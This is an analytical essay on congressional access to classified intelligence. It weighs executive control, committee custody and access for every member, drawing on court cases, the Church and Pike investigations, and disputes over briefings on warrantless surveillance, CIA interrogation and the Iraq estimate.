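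The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's 2025 rules let leaders of other committees bring cleared staff. The 2023 rules, printed in the Congressional Record, allowed this only for the Appropriations and Armed Services committees. But the 2025 rules also dropped the requirement that the chair put each decision on a leader's request in writing and send the leader a copy, so a chair can now turn down a leader's request without a written answer.

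## Three views of who should decide what legislators may read

The House committee has tightened its rules for members outside the committee, while the Senate committee still lets its members share most documents with colleagues. The Constitution settles neither arrangement. It makes the president commander in chief and gives Congress the power to make laws and appropriate money, but it does not mention classified documents.

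Supporters of executive control hold that the president decides which secrets reach Congress and who there may read them. Supporters of committee custody want each chamber to trust a small group of its members to hold the documents and decide for the rest. Others argue that every elected legislator should be able to read anything relevant to a vote.

These views overlap in practice. Government lawyers, for example, have praised the intelligence committees as a safe way to share secrets with Congress, while denying that Congress can demand everything it wants through them.

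### The case for executive control

The Justice Department's *Brief for the Appellees*, filed at the Supreme Court in February 1989, makes a detailed case for executive control. The dispute began with section 630 of a spending law that Congress passed in December 1987. The section barred agencies from spending money on secrecy agreements that obstructed employees' right to communicate with members of Congress. It also barred spending on agreements that interfered with Congress's right to obtain executive branch information "in a secure manner", as Congress's own rules defined it. The American Foreign Service Association, which represents diplomats, and seven members of Congress sued to enforce the section.

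The department argued that the president must control national security information, including information going to Congress, because he commands the armed forces, heads the executive branch and represents the country abroad. It concluded that whoever decides to hand over a secret must answer to the president, and that Congress cannot give a junior official the right to make that decision.

The lawyers supported this with examples from history. George Washington refused to give the House the papers on the Jay Treaty with Britain, and Thomas Jefferson held back material on the Burr conspiracy. In 1941 Attorney General Robert Jackson refused a House committee's request for FBI records, saying that the bureau kept such information "within the fewest possible hands".

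These precedents show that presidents have long withheld documents and that Congress has often accepted this, but not that Congress had to. Jefferson withheld material on Burr with the House's permission, since its resolution exempted anything he thought the public welfare required him to keep secret. The Jay papers concerned a treaty, and the Constitution gives the Senate, but not the House, a part in approving treaties.

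On practical grounds, the department pointed out that the need-to-know test limits even cabinet secretaries, and it saw no reason to exempt legislators. Briefing a few committee members preserves the test, but if any official could brief any of the 535 members of Congress, nobody could control or trace where a secret went. Legislators are also harder to discipline than officials because they do not answer to a single superior.

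The government was not proposing to keep Congress in the dark. As evidence of cooperation, the Justice Department reported how many classified briefings the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had given:

| | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings for members of Congress | 111 | 66 |
| Briefings for congressional staff | 738 | 711 |

In 1988, the CIA briefed committee staff more than ten times as often as committee members, so the officials' preferred channel already reached well beyond a handful of elected legislators. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, gave members and staff more than 175 further briefings and submissions that year. These counts do not show what the agencies left out.

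Each added reader almost certainly adds some risk, but how much depends on how many people can already read the document. By 1989 more than half of the government's civilian and military employees had signed one of the two secrecy agreements in the case. Most of them could not have read any particular secret, but 535 legislators would be a small addition to a group of that size. The executive branch also had leaks. Ronald Reagan set up a task force in 1982 after what the department called "numerous improper disclosures", and its recommendations led every agency to require secrecy agreements from people with access to classified information.

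The argument is much stronger for compartmented material, where the whole list of readers may be short. An intelligence security committee wrote in 1984 that "no risk is tolerable" with such material. Taken literally, that standard would rule out every reader, so officials must in practice be weighing the risk against the reader's usefulness. Supporters of wider access would say that Congress should make that judgment for its own members.

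### How far the Egan decision reaches

Executive officials often base their claim on one passage in the Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a laborer at a base in Bremerton, Washington, that serviced Trident nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a security clearance in 1983, citing his convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, his failure to disclose earlier convictions, and his past drinking problems. The job required a clearance, so the Navy removed him.

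Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. Justice Harry Blackmun described the issue before the Court as the "narrow question" of whether the statute allowed the board to review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance. The Court decided five to three that it did not.

In reaching that answer, Blackmun wrote that the president's authority to classify national security information and control access to it comes primarily from the Constitution and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant".

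*Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher 2009), a memorandum for the Law Library of Congress, lists letters and testimony in which Justice Department officials cited Blackmun's passage to Congress between 2003 and 2007. Attorney General Michael Mukasey, for example, used it in a letter to Speaker Nancy Pelosi to support the president's "constitutional control" of national security information. In 2003 another official told a Senate committee that the president's power over clearance decisions was "exclusive", a word that does not appear in the passage.

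There are good reasons to doubt that the passage extends to Congress. The Navy and the board both belong to the executive branch, and Congress was not a party to the case. Egan's lawyer was defending Egan and had little reason to defend the powers of Congress. The Justice Department had told the Court that the issue was "one of statutory construction". When Blackmun discussed who is trustworthy enough to see secrets, he referred to people holding positions in the executive branch. Legislators hold no such positions and need no clearance.

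Blackmun also wrote that courts are reluctant to intrude on the president's authority in military and national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", a qualification that officials tend to leave out. Fisher concluded from this that the president may act where Congress has passed no law but may not act against a law.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than Blackmun's sentence, in which he described when judges hold back without deciding how far Congress may go in legislating on secrets. His remark about controlling access is also not limited to employees. Fisher was writing for an arm of Congress, which has an interest in a narrow reading, just as the Justice Department has an interest in a broad one.

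Lower courts have not settled the matter. By 2009 more than 180 reported decisions had mentioned the case. Some judges treated it as a ruling about a personnel statute, while others read it as imposing a general duty to defer to the president on national security. But Fisher pointed out that a judge's duty to defer does not bind legislators, who have powers of their own under the Constitution.

Another part of the opinion may even help the committees. The Supreme Court repeated an earlier remark that an agency head responsible for classified information in his custody should have the final say on which employees to trust with it. A committee with its own safe and security rules could claim the same final say over who uses the safe. The Court was not thinking of Congress when it wrote this, but it was not thinking of Congress in the passage that executive officials like to quote either.

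*Egan* therefore firmly supports the executive branch's control over its own employees' clearances, but offers much weaker support for the claim that the president may decide which legislators read a document.

### The question the courts left open

The lawsuit over section 630 came closer to that claim. In May 1988 a federal district court in Washington ruled for the government, holding that the section unconstitutionally interfered with the president's power to protect national security information. If the Supreme Court had agreed, supporters of executive control would have had the precedent they needed.

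In *American Foreign Service Assn. v. Garfinkel* (1989), the Supreme Court set that ruling aside without expressing an opinion on the constitutional question. Much of the dispute had faded by then. The agencies had dropped the most contested word, "classifiable", from their secrecy agreements, and both sides agreed that the provisions on Congress only preserved existing rights. Nobody had shown the Court that an employee had been stopped from telling Congress something. The Court told the district court not to rule on the relative powers of Congress and the president unless it found doing so "imperative".

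The case also shows how hard it is for individual legislators to get an answer from a court. The district court held that the members of Congress who sued lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case. The Justice Department argued that Congress should pursue information through official channels such as a subpoena. An outside member normally cannot issue a subpoena, because that power belongs to committees.

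With no ruling against them, presidents have continued to assert the power to withhold information in signing statements, which explain how they intend to apply a law they have just signed. One example is the White House's *Statement by the President* (2025), issued on 18 December when Donald Trump signed the annual defense bill. Trump listed 25 provisions that, in his view, purport to require him to give Congress legally privileged information. He said his administration would treat them in line with his "constitutional authority to withhold information" where disclosure could harm national security, foreign relations or the executive branch's internal deliberations.

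Trump singled out section 1622, which concerns telling Congress about sensitive programs and operations that "become compromised or fail". It is obvious why legislators would want that information and why an agency might not volunteer it. He said he would carry out the section only as far as was consistent with his authority to control the spread of sensitive national security information.

The other sections on the list vary widely, as the text of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) shows. Section 6303 requires notifying several committees of how closing an embassy or consulate would affect intelligence work. Section 6102(b)(3) limits what the president may publish about the classified intelligence budget, which makes it an odd entry on a list of duties to inform Congress. Trump separately objected to section 6504, which he said would require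 clearances for "certain persons". That section concerns chaplains at the CIA, not legislators or their aides.

A signing statement does not repeal any part of a law, and this one does not identify any report that the administration would withhold. It will probably influence the officials who prepare the reports, because they now know that the president will support them if they leave something out. Legislators may have trouble noticing the omission.

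### The Church and Pike investigations

The two intelligence committees grew out of investigations in which Congress tried to settle its disputes with the president case by case. In January 1975, after press reports that the CIA had spied on Americans, the Senate set up a temporary committee under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. The Church Committee found that the CIA had opened private mail and that the FBI had run campaigns against domestic political groups. It also uncovered plots to assassinate foreign leaders.

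President Gerald Ford asked the committee to keep its assassination report secret. The committee took the report to a closed session of the Senate in November 1975 and published it after the Senate declined to vote on the matter. The committee still finished its work and, in its final report in April 1976, recommended a permanent oversight committee.

A House investigation under Otis Pike, a Democrat from New York, went worse. In September 1975 the Pike Committee released a summary of intelligence from just before the 1973 Middle East war. The Ford administration objected to four words in it about Egypt's "greater communications security", because they could reveal that the United States was listening in. The administration stopped sending the committee classified documents and demanded the return of those it had already supplied.

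The committee regained access only after accepting that the president could block the release of classified material, unless a court decided otherwise. In January 1976 it voted to publish its final report anyway. The full House voted 246 to 124 to keep the report secret unless the president cleared it. Someone leaked a copy, and the *Village Voice*, a New York newspaper, printed long extracts in February. A House ethics investigation did not identify the source.

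Supporters of all three views can cite the Pike affair. Supporters of executive control see it as evidence that Congress cannot keep a secret, while supporters of committee custody think it shows why a chamber needs a trusted body and an agreed procedure before the next dispute begins. Pike's own complaint, that the House had voted to suppress a document it had not read, is closer to the case for wider access.

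The Senate acted first on the lessons of both investigations, adopting Resolution 400 on 19 May 1976, about three months after the leak. The text, as printed by the U.S. Senate, transferred the Church Committee's records to the new permanent committee and allowed it to skip subjects that the Church Committee had studied adequately. The House adopted Resolution 658 more than a year later, on 14 July 1977. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' notes to its rules, this resolution gave the new House committee the papers of the previous select committee (the Pike Committee), which the House Clerk had been holding.

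### The settlement and the case for committee custody

The two resolutions gave the agencies some of the assurances they had wanted in 1975. No committee member may publish protected information on their own. The ethics committees must investigate unauthorized disclosures of protected intelligence, and can recommend penalties including censure, removal from a committee and expulsion from Congress. Each intelligence committee may let a representative of the president attend its closed meetings.

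In return, Congress gained permanent committees that can demand documents. The Senate committee can issue subpoenas, signed by its chairman, its vice chairman or a member the chairman chooses. Each chamber also barred most funding for intelligence agencies unless it had first passed a bill authorizing their activities. This gives the committees, which draft those bills, leverage over agencies that ignore them.

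Resolution 400 has a weaker provision on documents. It states that agencies "should" supply any document the Senate committee requests, but only as the "sense of the Senate", which is a nonbinding opinion. It also states that the Senate does not acquiesce in any practice that the law does not authorize. Each side kept its constitutional claims and agreed on a way of working without resolving them. The arrangement has held for almost fifty years, though signing statements show that presidents have not given up their claims.

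Supporters of committee custody can make a good case from this history. A standing committee has a secure room, trained staff and members who come to know the agencies well enough to notice an evasive answer. If a secret leaks, investigators have a limited number of people to question. The rest of the chamber still benefits, because each committee must promptly alert its chamber, or another committee, to matters that need attention. The Senate committee must also report to the Senate at least once a quarter.

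To keep its committee from becoming a closed group, the House normally limits members to four of any six consecutive Congresses. The chair, the ranking minority member and the two party leaders are exempt. The committee had 13 members at its creation, and since 2023 it has been allowed up to 25. Restricting access to a small trusted group therefore doesn't require a particular size, since the House has nearly doubled the number while keeping the principle and could presumably add more.

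The weakness of committee custody is that the committee, which has a duty to alert the chamber, decides which matters need the chamber's attention. Members outside the committee cannot check that decision without seeing the documents, so they have to trust that the committee has not grown too close to the agencies it oversees. An official who worries about leaks asks for much the same trust, and a skeptical outside member may see little difference between trusting the committee and trusting the official.

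### Releasing secrets over a president's objection

Both resolutions give Congress a way to publish classified information even if the president objects. This procedure applies when the executive branch supplied the information and wants it kept secret. The committee can publish information from other sources by its own vote.

In the Senate, the steps are as follows:

1. Any member of the intelligence committee can request a vote on release, and the committee must meet to vote within five days.
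2. If the committee votes for release, it informs the Senate's majority and minority leaders, consults them and then notifies the president.
3. The president has five days to object. He must do so personally and in writing, give reasons, and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in release. If he does not object, the committee may publish.
4. If he objects, the two leaders acting jointly, or a majority of the committee, may refer the question to the full Senate.
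5. The Senate considers the matter in closed session, normally on the fourth day it sits after the committee reports it.
6. The Senate then votes in public, without debate and without revealing the information. It can order the release of all or part of the information, forbid it, or send the matter back to the committee, which then makes the final decision.

The House procedure differs in several places:

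1. Any committee member can again force a vote within five days. After a vote for release, the committee has to notify only the president, not the party leaders.
2. The president has the same five days and must object in the same form.
3. If he objects, the committee can publish only with the House's permission. A majority of the committee may refer the question to the House with a recommendation.
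4. The chair reports the matter on the next day the House sits. If the chair has not moved for a closed session within four sitting days, any representative may do so.
5. If the House agrees to a closed session, members debate the recommendation for up to two hours. The chair and the ranking minority member each control half the time.
6. The House votes in public without revealing the information. If it rejects the recommendation, the matter goes back to the committee for another one.

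A president's objection therefore moves the decision from the committee to the full chamber, where the president has no vote, so it is not a veto. But the process can easily stop before the full chamber decides. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* states that a Senate dispute "is referred" to the full Senate, but the resolution itself makes the referral optional. A House committee majority can also let the matter drop after an objection. Members outside the committee cannot start the process in either chamber, although any representative can help move it forward once the committee has reported.

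The closed session also matters to members outside the committees because it is one of the few times every legislator in a chamber can hear a disputed secret before voting on it. In the House, however, two hours of debate would leave most representatives no time to ask a question.

Neither chamber appears ever to have gone through all these steps to publish something over a president's written objection. The threat of doing so may be enough to make both sides compromise. Or the committees may not want to fight a president whose agencies supply their documents and who could stop supplying them, as Ford did in 1975.

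### The case for access by every member

The simplest argument for wider access is that all legislators vote on the same laws. The defense act that Trump signed in December 2025 authorizes intelligence spending for the year, but the main amounts are not in its text. Congress put them in a classified schedule to be sent to the two chambers' appropriations committees and the president. A legislator without access to the schedule could vote for the spending without being able to tell from the bill how much it was.

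On this view, voting on intelligence laws is enough to give every legislator a need to know, and voters have already decided whom to trust with the job. If a committee can keep information from a representative, it can leave that district's voters with less of a say than voters elsewhere.

House rules give this argument some support. Under them, the intelligence committee "shall" make classified information it has decided not to publish available to other representatives, whereas the matching sentence in Senate Resolution 400 uses "may". But the House duty applies "under such regulations" as the committee itself writes, and those regulations now include the written request, the four factors and the committee vote. They leave representatives with only a right to ask for information that the House rule comes close to requiring the committee to share.

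Legislators who were refused access have made the same case in plainer terms. In 2007 the White House denied Peter DeFazio, an Oregon Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, access to classified plans for keeping the government running after an attack. He said he could not believe that it would refuse a member of Congress. In 2013 Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, sought information about the surveillance programs that the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden had exposed. He told the *Guardian* that he could not do his job without basic information about them. Members of both parties made these complaints, which concerned refusals or delays by both the executive branch and the House Intelligence Committee.

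Supporters of wider access also point to the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, under which legislators "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in Congress. The leading case on secrets is *Gravel v. United States* (1972). In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska convened a subcommittee at night and read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He placed the rest in the public record. A grand jury investigating the leak then called one of his aides to testify.

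The Supreme Court held that the clause protected Gravel for what he did at the meeting, and protected the aide for help that would have been a legislative act if Gravel had done it himself. The clause did not cover Gravel's arrangement with a private publisher to print the papers as a book. The grand jury could ask about that arrangement, and about how the papers reached Gravel, as long as the questions did not involve legislative acts.

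*Gravel* protects people who already have classified information, but it gives no legislator a right to read any. Senator Gravel got his from a leaker, not from a committee or an agency. The Speech or Debate Clause also refers only to questioning in "any other Place", so a chamber can still punish its own members. A senator who read a secret aloud on the Senate floor could not be prosecuted for the speech but could still be censured or expelled.

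The ruling may even make committees more cautious. If prosecutors cannot charge a legislator for revealing a secret in debate, the agencies have to rely on the chamber to punish its own members. Officials who doubt that the chamber will do so have a reason to limit what they send.

The committees' main reply is that sources will stop sharing if Congress controls its documents loosely. John Jay made a similar argument long before the committees existed. He wrote in the *Federalist*, a series of essays in favor of the Constitution, that some people with useful intelligence would trust the president's secrecy but not the Senate's, and would trust "a large popular assembly" even less. The Justice Department quoted him in its 1989 brief. The modern version is that a foreign intelligence service or an informant may hold back if they cannot tell who in Washington will read what they provide.

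This reply is hard to test because nobody can easily measure information that a source never provides. Its supporters often cite the Pike affair, but the Ford administration cut off the documents because a committee had voted to publish something, not because outside members had read too much. The episode shows that an administration can punish Congress for a disclosure it dislikes. It is much weaker evidence that sources would withhold information if more legislators could read it in a secure room.

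Still, the risk remains, because the committees cannot easily tell when an agency has sent them less than it could, even if a law requires it to keep them informed. When a chair refuses access to a member from outside the committee, outsiders cannot tell whether the chair is protecting the flow of documents that makes oversight possible or protecting the agency.

### Where evidence could help

This disagreement is partly about principle, and no evidence will settle whether a president or a legislature should make the final decision about secrets. But the three views also depend on checkable factual claims.

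If most legislators who read a technical report for a few hours without notes, copies or advisers learn too little to judge it, opening the secure room to all 535 members would change less than supporters hope. That would strengthen the case for relying on a committee with expert staff, but it could equally support letting members outside the committee bring their own cleared experts.

Supporters of executive control expect leaks if more people are given access, while supporters of wider access expect better-informed votes. Both could be wrong, because legislators might not come to read the material. Even if access were restricted to the committee, its members could use secrets selectively for party advantage. Critics saw this in the House committee's 2018 vote to release a Republican memo on surveillance.

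Finally, it may matter who keeps the documents. Under a read-and-return arrangement, an agency brings a document to a legislator, who reads it and hands it back. If this informs legislators as well as a document in the committee's own safe does, the long struggle over custody has mattered little. But custody determines how independent the oversight can be if an agency can withdraw pages, watch what its overseers look up or change the terms halfway through. The Senate committee and the CIA fought over this when committee staff examined interrogation records on computers at a site the agency controlled.

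## Whether legislators can judge what they read without notes, copies or advisers

Legislators often learn a secret on condition that they write nothing down, take nothing away or bring nobody to help them. There are sensible reasons for these conditions. A committee can number a document, lock it up and check each evening that it is still there, but it cannot do this for handwritten notes it doesn't know about. Notes can also be more dangerous than the original, because a reader tends to write down the most important names and figures and may leave off the markings that show the page is secret. Each copy is another complete version that could be lost, and gives investigators another place to look after a leak.

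Letting legislators bring advisers increases the risk of a leak because more people read the document. If each of the 535 members of Congress brought one aide, the number of readers would double. Clearances reduce the risk but do not remove it. The Senate committee's former security director had been responsible for protecting classified information. In December 2018 a court sentenced him to prison for lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters, though prosecutors did not charge him with disclosing classified information.

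This case is sound about the risks of notes, copies and advisers, but it covers only those risks and rests on the assumption that legislators can do their work without these aids.

### Rockefeller's letter to the vice president

On 17 July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat and the Senate committee's vice chairman, attended a briefing on a secret National Security Agency program that intercepted communications within the United States without court orders. Rockefeller had been vice chairman since January, but his staff said he first heard of the program that day (UPI, 2005). Vice President Dick Cheney also took part in the discussion, as did the director of central intelligence, the director of the National Security Agency, the Senate committee's Republican chairman Pat Roberts, and the top two members of the House committee.

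Rockefeller wrote to Cheney the same day. In the letter, which Media Matters (2006) quoted, he described himself as "neither a technician nor an attorney". Because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the program. According to the Norman Lear Center's *Read Rockefeller's Letter*, he wrote by hand because he could not tell even a typist about the program, and he told Cheney he was keeping a sealed copy.

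He had few useful options after that. Talking Points Memo reported that he could not discuss the program with his staff or even with other senators on the committee. He could have asked officials more questions or talked to the few other legislators who knew. He could have forced a committee vote on making the program public, but most of his colleagues would first have had to be told about it, and he wanted advice more than publicity. He could have described the program on the Senate floor, at the risk of expulsion, or voted against the agency's budget without telling anyone why.

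Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, after the program became public. Roberts said he was "puzzled" by it and disputed both Rockefeller's concerns and the idea that Rockefeller had been powerless to act on them (The Washington Times, 2005). Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller, as vice chairman, had more leverage than most senators and could have kept pressing the White House to clear one lawyer for him. The letter achieved little. Rockefeller said the administration never addressed his concerns (NBC News, *A glimpse inside the supersecret world of intel*). The journalist James Risen found no evidence that Cheney had replied, according to a passage quoted by the EFF, a digital rights group.

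In an interview quoted in The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'*, Cheney dismissed the letter as self-protection and maintained that nobody in the room had objected. He also said that Rockefeller could not find the letter and had to ask Cheney's office for a copy. If so, even the sealed copy was not a reliable record. But Rockefeller wrote the letter on the day of the briefing, more than two years before the scandal, so he did not invent his doubts with hindsight. Even if he wrote it to protect himself, it could still be accurate about what he did not understand.

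An adviser might have changed Rockefeller's judgment. Jane Harman, the House committee's ranking Democrat, opposed the program only after learning that it violated the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law that governs such wiretaps, according to the law blog Balkinization (2008). The blog, which was critical of the program, argued that briefed legislators knew far less about the law than the officials briefing them, while hundreds of lawyers and others saw the problem as soon as the program became public. A cleared lawyer could have raised it in 2003. The administration's lawyers would no doubt have disagreed, but Rockefeller would have heard both sides.

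It is also unclear whether the law required him to go without advice. Limiting a briefing to the Gang of Eight does not obviously forbid its members to consult a cleared aide. Kathleen Clark, a law professor, proposed that the committees adopt a rule letting briefed leaders share information with cleared committee staff where oversight requires it. Point of Order's *Kathleen Clark on the "Right to Counsel" in Intelligence Oversight* (2011) explained that by "counsel" she meant expert advice of any kind, not only legal advice. Under such a rule, a legislator would not have to decide alone, on the day of a briefing, whether asking for help was a breach.

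### The 2009 dispute over interrogation briefings

Rockefeller's letter at least recorded what he thought on a particular day. In 2009, Congress and the CIA argued for weeks about 2002 briefings that had left almost no written record.

The briefings concerned what the CIA called enhanced interrogation techniques (EITs), which included waterboarding, a form of near drowning. The Justice Department approved the techniques on 1 August 2002 for use on Abu Zubaydah, a terrorism suspect in CIA custody. The CIA did not tell the leaders of the two intelligence committees about the techniques until September, after it had begun using them, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014).

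The CIA's *Member Briefings on Enhanced Interrogation Techniques (EITs)* (2009), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released on 7 May 2009, is a table of 40 congressional briefings. The first entry is for the House committee's leaders on 4 September 2002, and the second is for the Senate committee's leaders on 27 September. Both list the subject as the use of the techniques on Abu Zubaydah, including those "that had been employed".

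If the entries were right, two prominent Democrats had known about the techniques from the start: Nancy Pelosi, the House committee's ranking member in 2002 and Speaker of the House by 2009, and Bob Graham of Florida, who had chaired the Senate committee. But in a cover letter quoted in emptywheel's national security blog post *Why Is Pat Roberts So Quiet* (2009), CIA director Leon Panetta explained that his agency's list came from old memos and from notes of participants' "best recollections". He left it to the House committee to decide whether the list was accurate.

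#### What Graham's notebooks proved

Graham had long carried a small spiral notebook to record what he did each day. When the controversy began, he asked the CIA when it had briefed him. He told C-SPAN, in an interview excerpted by Crooks and Liars (2009), that the agency gave him four dates, two in April and two in September 2002. His notebooks and daily schedule showed no briefing on three of the four, and the CIA agreed that its records were wrong.

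The notebooks disproved the set of dates the CIA had given Graham privately, but not the published list. The only 2002 date on that list for him is 27 September, and he accepted that a meeting took place that day. The April dates in the private set were doubtful anyway, because the Justice Department did not approve the techniques until at least three months later.

The notebooks also could not show what the CIA told Graham on 27 September. He could log the topics and number of his briefings but not take full notes on their content, according to a second Crooks and Liars (2009) post. In emptywheel's *Senator Bob Graham Clarifies His Briefing*, he described an entry that named the CIA's head of congressional affairs with a line beside the name, which suggests that other officials came too. Graham relied on memory for the rest. He recalled hearing what the agencies had learned from captured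 suspects, and his impression was that they had used traditional methods. Richard Shelby, the committee's Republican vice chairman, attended the same briefing and remembered it differently.

The two men may also have had staff with them. The CIA's list includes two Senate committee staff members, whom the 2014 study identifies as the staff directors. But emptywheel's *Graham Corroborates Pelosi* (2009) reports that Graham remembered no staff in the room and thought that including them would have defeated the purpose of a "tight hold" on the information.

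The Senate committee had no record of the briefing, and its investigators later found only a one-paragraph CIA memo stating that it had occurred.

Late in 2002, Graham asked for committee staff to visit interrogation sites and interview interrogators, which suggests that he had learned enough that year to want a closer look. A CIA memo from February 2003, quoted in emptywheel's *Senator Bob Graham* (2010), describes this as a request for the committee's own "assessment" of enhanced interrogation. That wording is the CIA's, so it does not establish what Graham knew in September. The CIA refused the request. Its officials discussed how to "get off the hook on the cheap" and delayed their next briefing until Graham had left the committee.

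#### The competing accounts of Pelosi's briefing

Pelosi and the CIA agreed that the agency had briefed her once, on 4 September 2002, and that the briefers described the interrogation techniques as legal. They disagreed about whether she learned that interrogators had already used them.

Pelosi's account became firmer over time. In December 2007 she recalled hearing about techniques the administration was "considering using in the future", a statement she repeated in *Pelosi Statement on Congressional Briefings on Enhanced Interrogation Techniques* (2009). On 23 April 2009, as quoted by PolitiFact, she insisted that nobody had told her that waterboarding or any other enhanced method was being used. Three weeks later, in *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference About Briefing on Enhanced Interrogation Techniques* (2009), she said that the briefers had mentioned waterboarding only to say that it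 "was not being employed". This accused the briefers of giving a false assurance, a much more serious charge than an omission. Pelosi also acknowledged that an aide had told her in February 2003 about a briefing for her successor on the use of certain techniques.

Panetta answered the next day in a statement quoted in JURIST's *CIA director says agency did not mislead Congress on interrogation techniques* (2009). He wrote that the agency's records from September 2002 indicated that its officers had briefed truthfully and described the techniques already in use. He again left the final judgment to Congress.

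The surviving documents do not show which account is correct. In February 2003 the CIA's general counsel reminded Harman that the agency had told the committees' leaders in September that the techniques were lawful "in the appropriate circumstances", which fits both accounts. The 2014 study describes a draft CIA memo about Pelosi's briefing that originally recorded that the House attendees had questioned whether the techniques would be legal if other countries used them. A CIA lawyer deleted that sentence, and a senior colleague approved the result, calling it "short and sweet".

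The deleted sentence is good evidence that the House leaders heard about the techniques and raised a doubt. It does not show whether they heard that the CIA had already used the techniques. It also shows the danger of letting the agency keep the only record, because the lawyer removed the objection that a legislator would most want to prove later.

The CIA's list had other mistakes. The agency conceded that it had wrongly listed a Senate staff member as attending a 2004 briefing, according to NBC News' *More errors in CIA interrogation briefing list*. An entry for March 2005 places Porter Goss with the House committee when he was running the CIA. Another lists a House aide, Paul Juola, at a September 2006 briefing. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Juola recalled walking members to the room and being told he could not go in. A CIA spokesman told the newspaper that the list was based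 on "notes, memos and recollections, not transcripts and recordings". These errors are good reasons to distrust the list on attendance, but they do not show that its description of Pelosi's briefing is false.

In July 2009, according to Roll Call's *Intelligence Democrats* (2009), Democrats on the House committee said Panetta had testified that the CIA had repeatedly misled Congress since 2001. This made Pelosi's general complaint more believable, but it did not establish what anyone told her on 4 September 2002, which is probably impossible to establish now.

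### Who read the Iraq estimate

Before the vote on war with Iraq, legislators could read the National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, a document in which the intelligence agencies set out their combined views in early October 2002. The agencies assessed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program and possessed biological weapons, according to the official WMD Commission's *Case Study*. These judgments proved badly wrong. The estimate ran to 92 pages, with a five-page summary, and the Senate voted for war in the early hours of 11 October, ten days after its release.

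The best-known count of its readers comes from a *Washington Post* report of April 2004, summarized by OODA Loop (2004). Several congressional aides responsible for safeguarding the material said that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives read beyond the summary. Guards watched the copies, and any member who came in person, without staff, could read one.

In 2007 another newspaper tried to check this by asking the senators themselves. For The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, reporters contacted all 69 sitting senators who had voted on the war, as well as former senators. The results were:

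| Answer | Senators |
|---|---|
| Had read the full estimate | 22 |
| Had not read it, or could not recall | 38 |
| No comment | 6 |
| Did not reply | 30 |

Neither number is reliable. Nearly five years after a vote that many had come to regret, the survey asked politicians whether they had read the estimate beforehand, so some may have overstated what they read. John Edwards, who sat on the Senate committee in 2002, told a campaign audience that he had read the estimate, then withdrew the claim.

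The lower figure is also doubtful. *The Hill* understood it to come from logs that senators had to sign, but a spokeswoman for Rockefeller, by then the committee's chairman, told the newspaper that no record of readers existed. A former senior intelligence staffer was certain that the total was below ten. But all but one of the Democrats on the Senate committee recalled reading the estimate. Democrats held a majority of the committee's 17 seats, so they alone would account for at least eight readers, more than the *Post*'s figure for the whole Senate. The aides may not have counted committee members who read it in their own offices.

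Even if the count of six were exactly right, it would not show that the reading conditions kept people away, because neither count includes a comparison with a similar document that legislators could take home or read with an aide. Aides may not even have been excluded, since *The Hill* reported that those with clearances could also read the estimate.

Committee members offer a rough comparison with other senators, because they had regular access to classified files and a cleared staff. By their own account, they read more than other senators. But James Inhofe, a Republican on the committee, acknowledged that he had not read the full estimate, and his colleague Richard Lugar could not recall whether he had, so easier access evidently did not lead every member to read it. The members' higher readership may also have little to do with their access and staff, since people on an intelligence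 committee are likely to be more interested in intelligence already.

The senators who explained why they had not read the full report mostly said they had relied on briefings or read only part of it. Bob Smith, a New Hampshire Republican, thought the briefings were so thorough that members commonly skipped full reports. John Kerry had read the summary and heard the rest from senior officials. Ben Nelson, a Nebraska Democrat, read the parts he considered most important. None of those quoted in the article blamed the rules on notes, copies or aides. Many were probably also short of time, with ten days to read the report and midterm elections less than a month away.

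The classified estimate contained caveats that the agencies had removed from the public version. The Senate committee later found that the agencies had misrepresented their own judgments by removing them, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. But senators who read the full estimate disagreed about it. Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, found enough in it to vote against the war, while Roberts concluded from it that Iraq had the weapons. Senators could see the agencies' doubts by reading the estimate, but they did not gain the skill to judge whether the agencies were doubtful enough.

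### What the four restrictions protect and cost

People who complain about secure rooms often don't distinguish between four restrictions. Each has a different purpose, and a committee could drop one while keeping the others.

| Restriction | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| No notes at all | Prevents written traces that nobody has registered | The reader relies on memory and cannot later prove what officials said |
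| Notes kept by the committee | Keeps notes as secure as the documents | The reader cannot work on them elsewhere and may need permission to see them again |
| No copies | Keeps the number of complete versions known | The reader cannot check exact wording later or set it beside other evidence |
| No advisers | Keeps the list of people who know short | The reader cannot test legal or technical claims |

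A complete ban on notes seems the hardest to justify when the committee has a safe. Notes stored there are no easier to steal than the documents next to them, and they can settle arguments years later. On 7 March 2005 the CIA again briefed the Senate committee's leaders on interrogation, and this time Rockefeller and the minority staff director took handwritten notes. Those notes were the committee's only records of the briefing when its investigators reconstructed events for the 2014 study. Similar notes from September 2002 might have spared Pelosi and Graham much of the argument, though a critic could still have accused them of misunderstanding what they heard.

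Storing notes with the committee is a reasonable compromise only if readers can get them back, and the House committee does not promise this to members of Congress who do not sit on it. If the agency kept the notes instead, it would have a reason to delay or refuse access when a legislator disputed its account, which is when the legislator would need them most.

A ban on copies hinders legislators less than a ban on notes, provided they can return to the document. A senator who forgets a figure in a 92-page estimate can look it up again. After an oral briefing, there is no document to consult, so notes are the only substitute. Copies also pose the greatest security risk of any written material, because a leaked copy reveals the exact text and may help an adversary identify its source.

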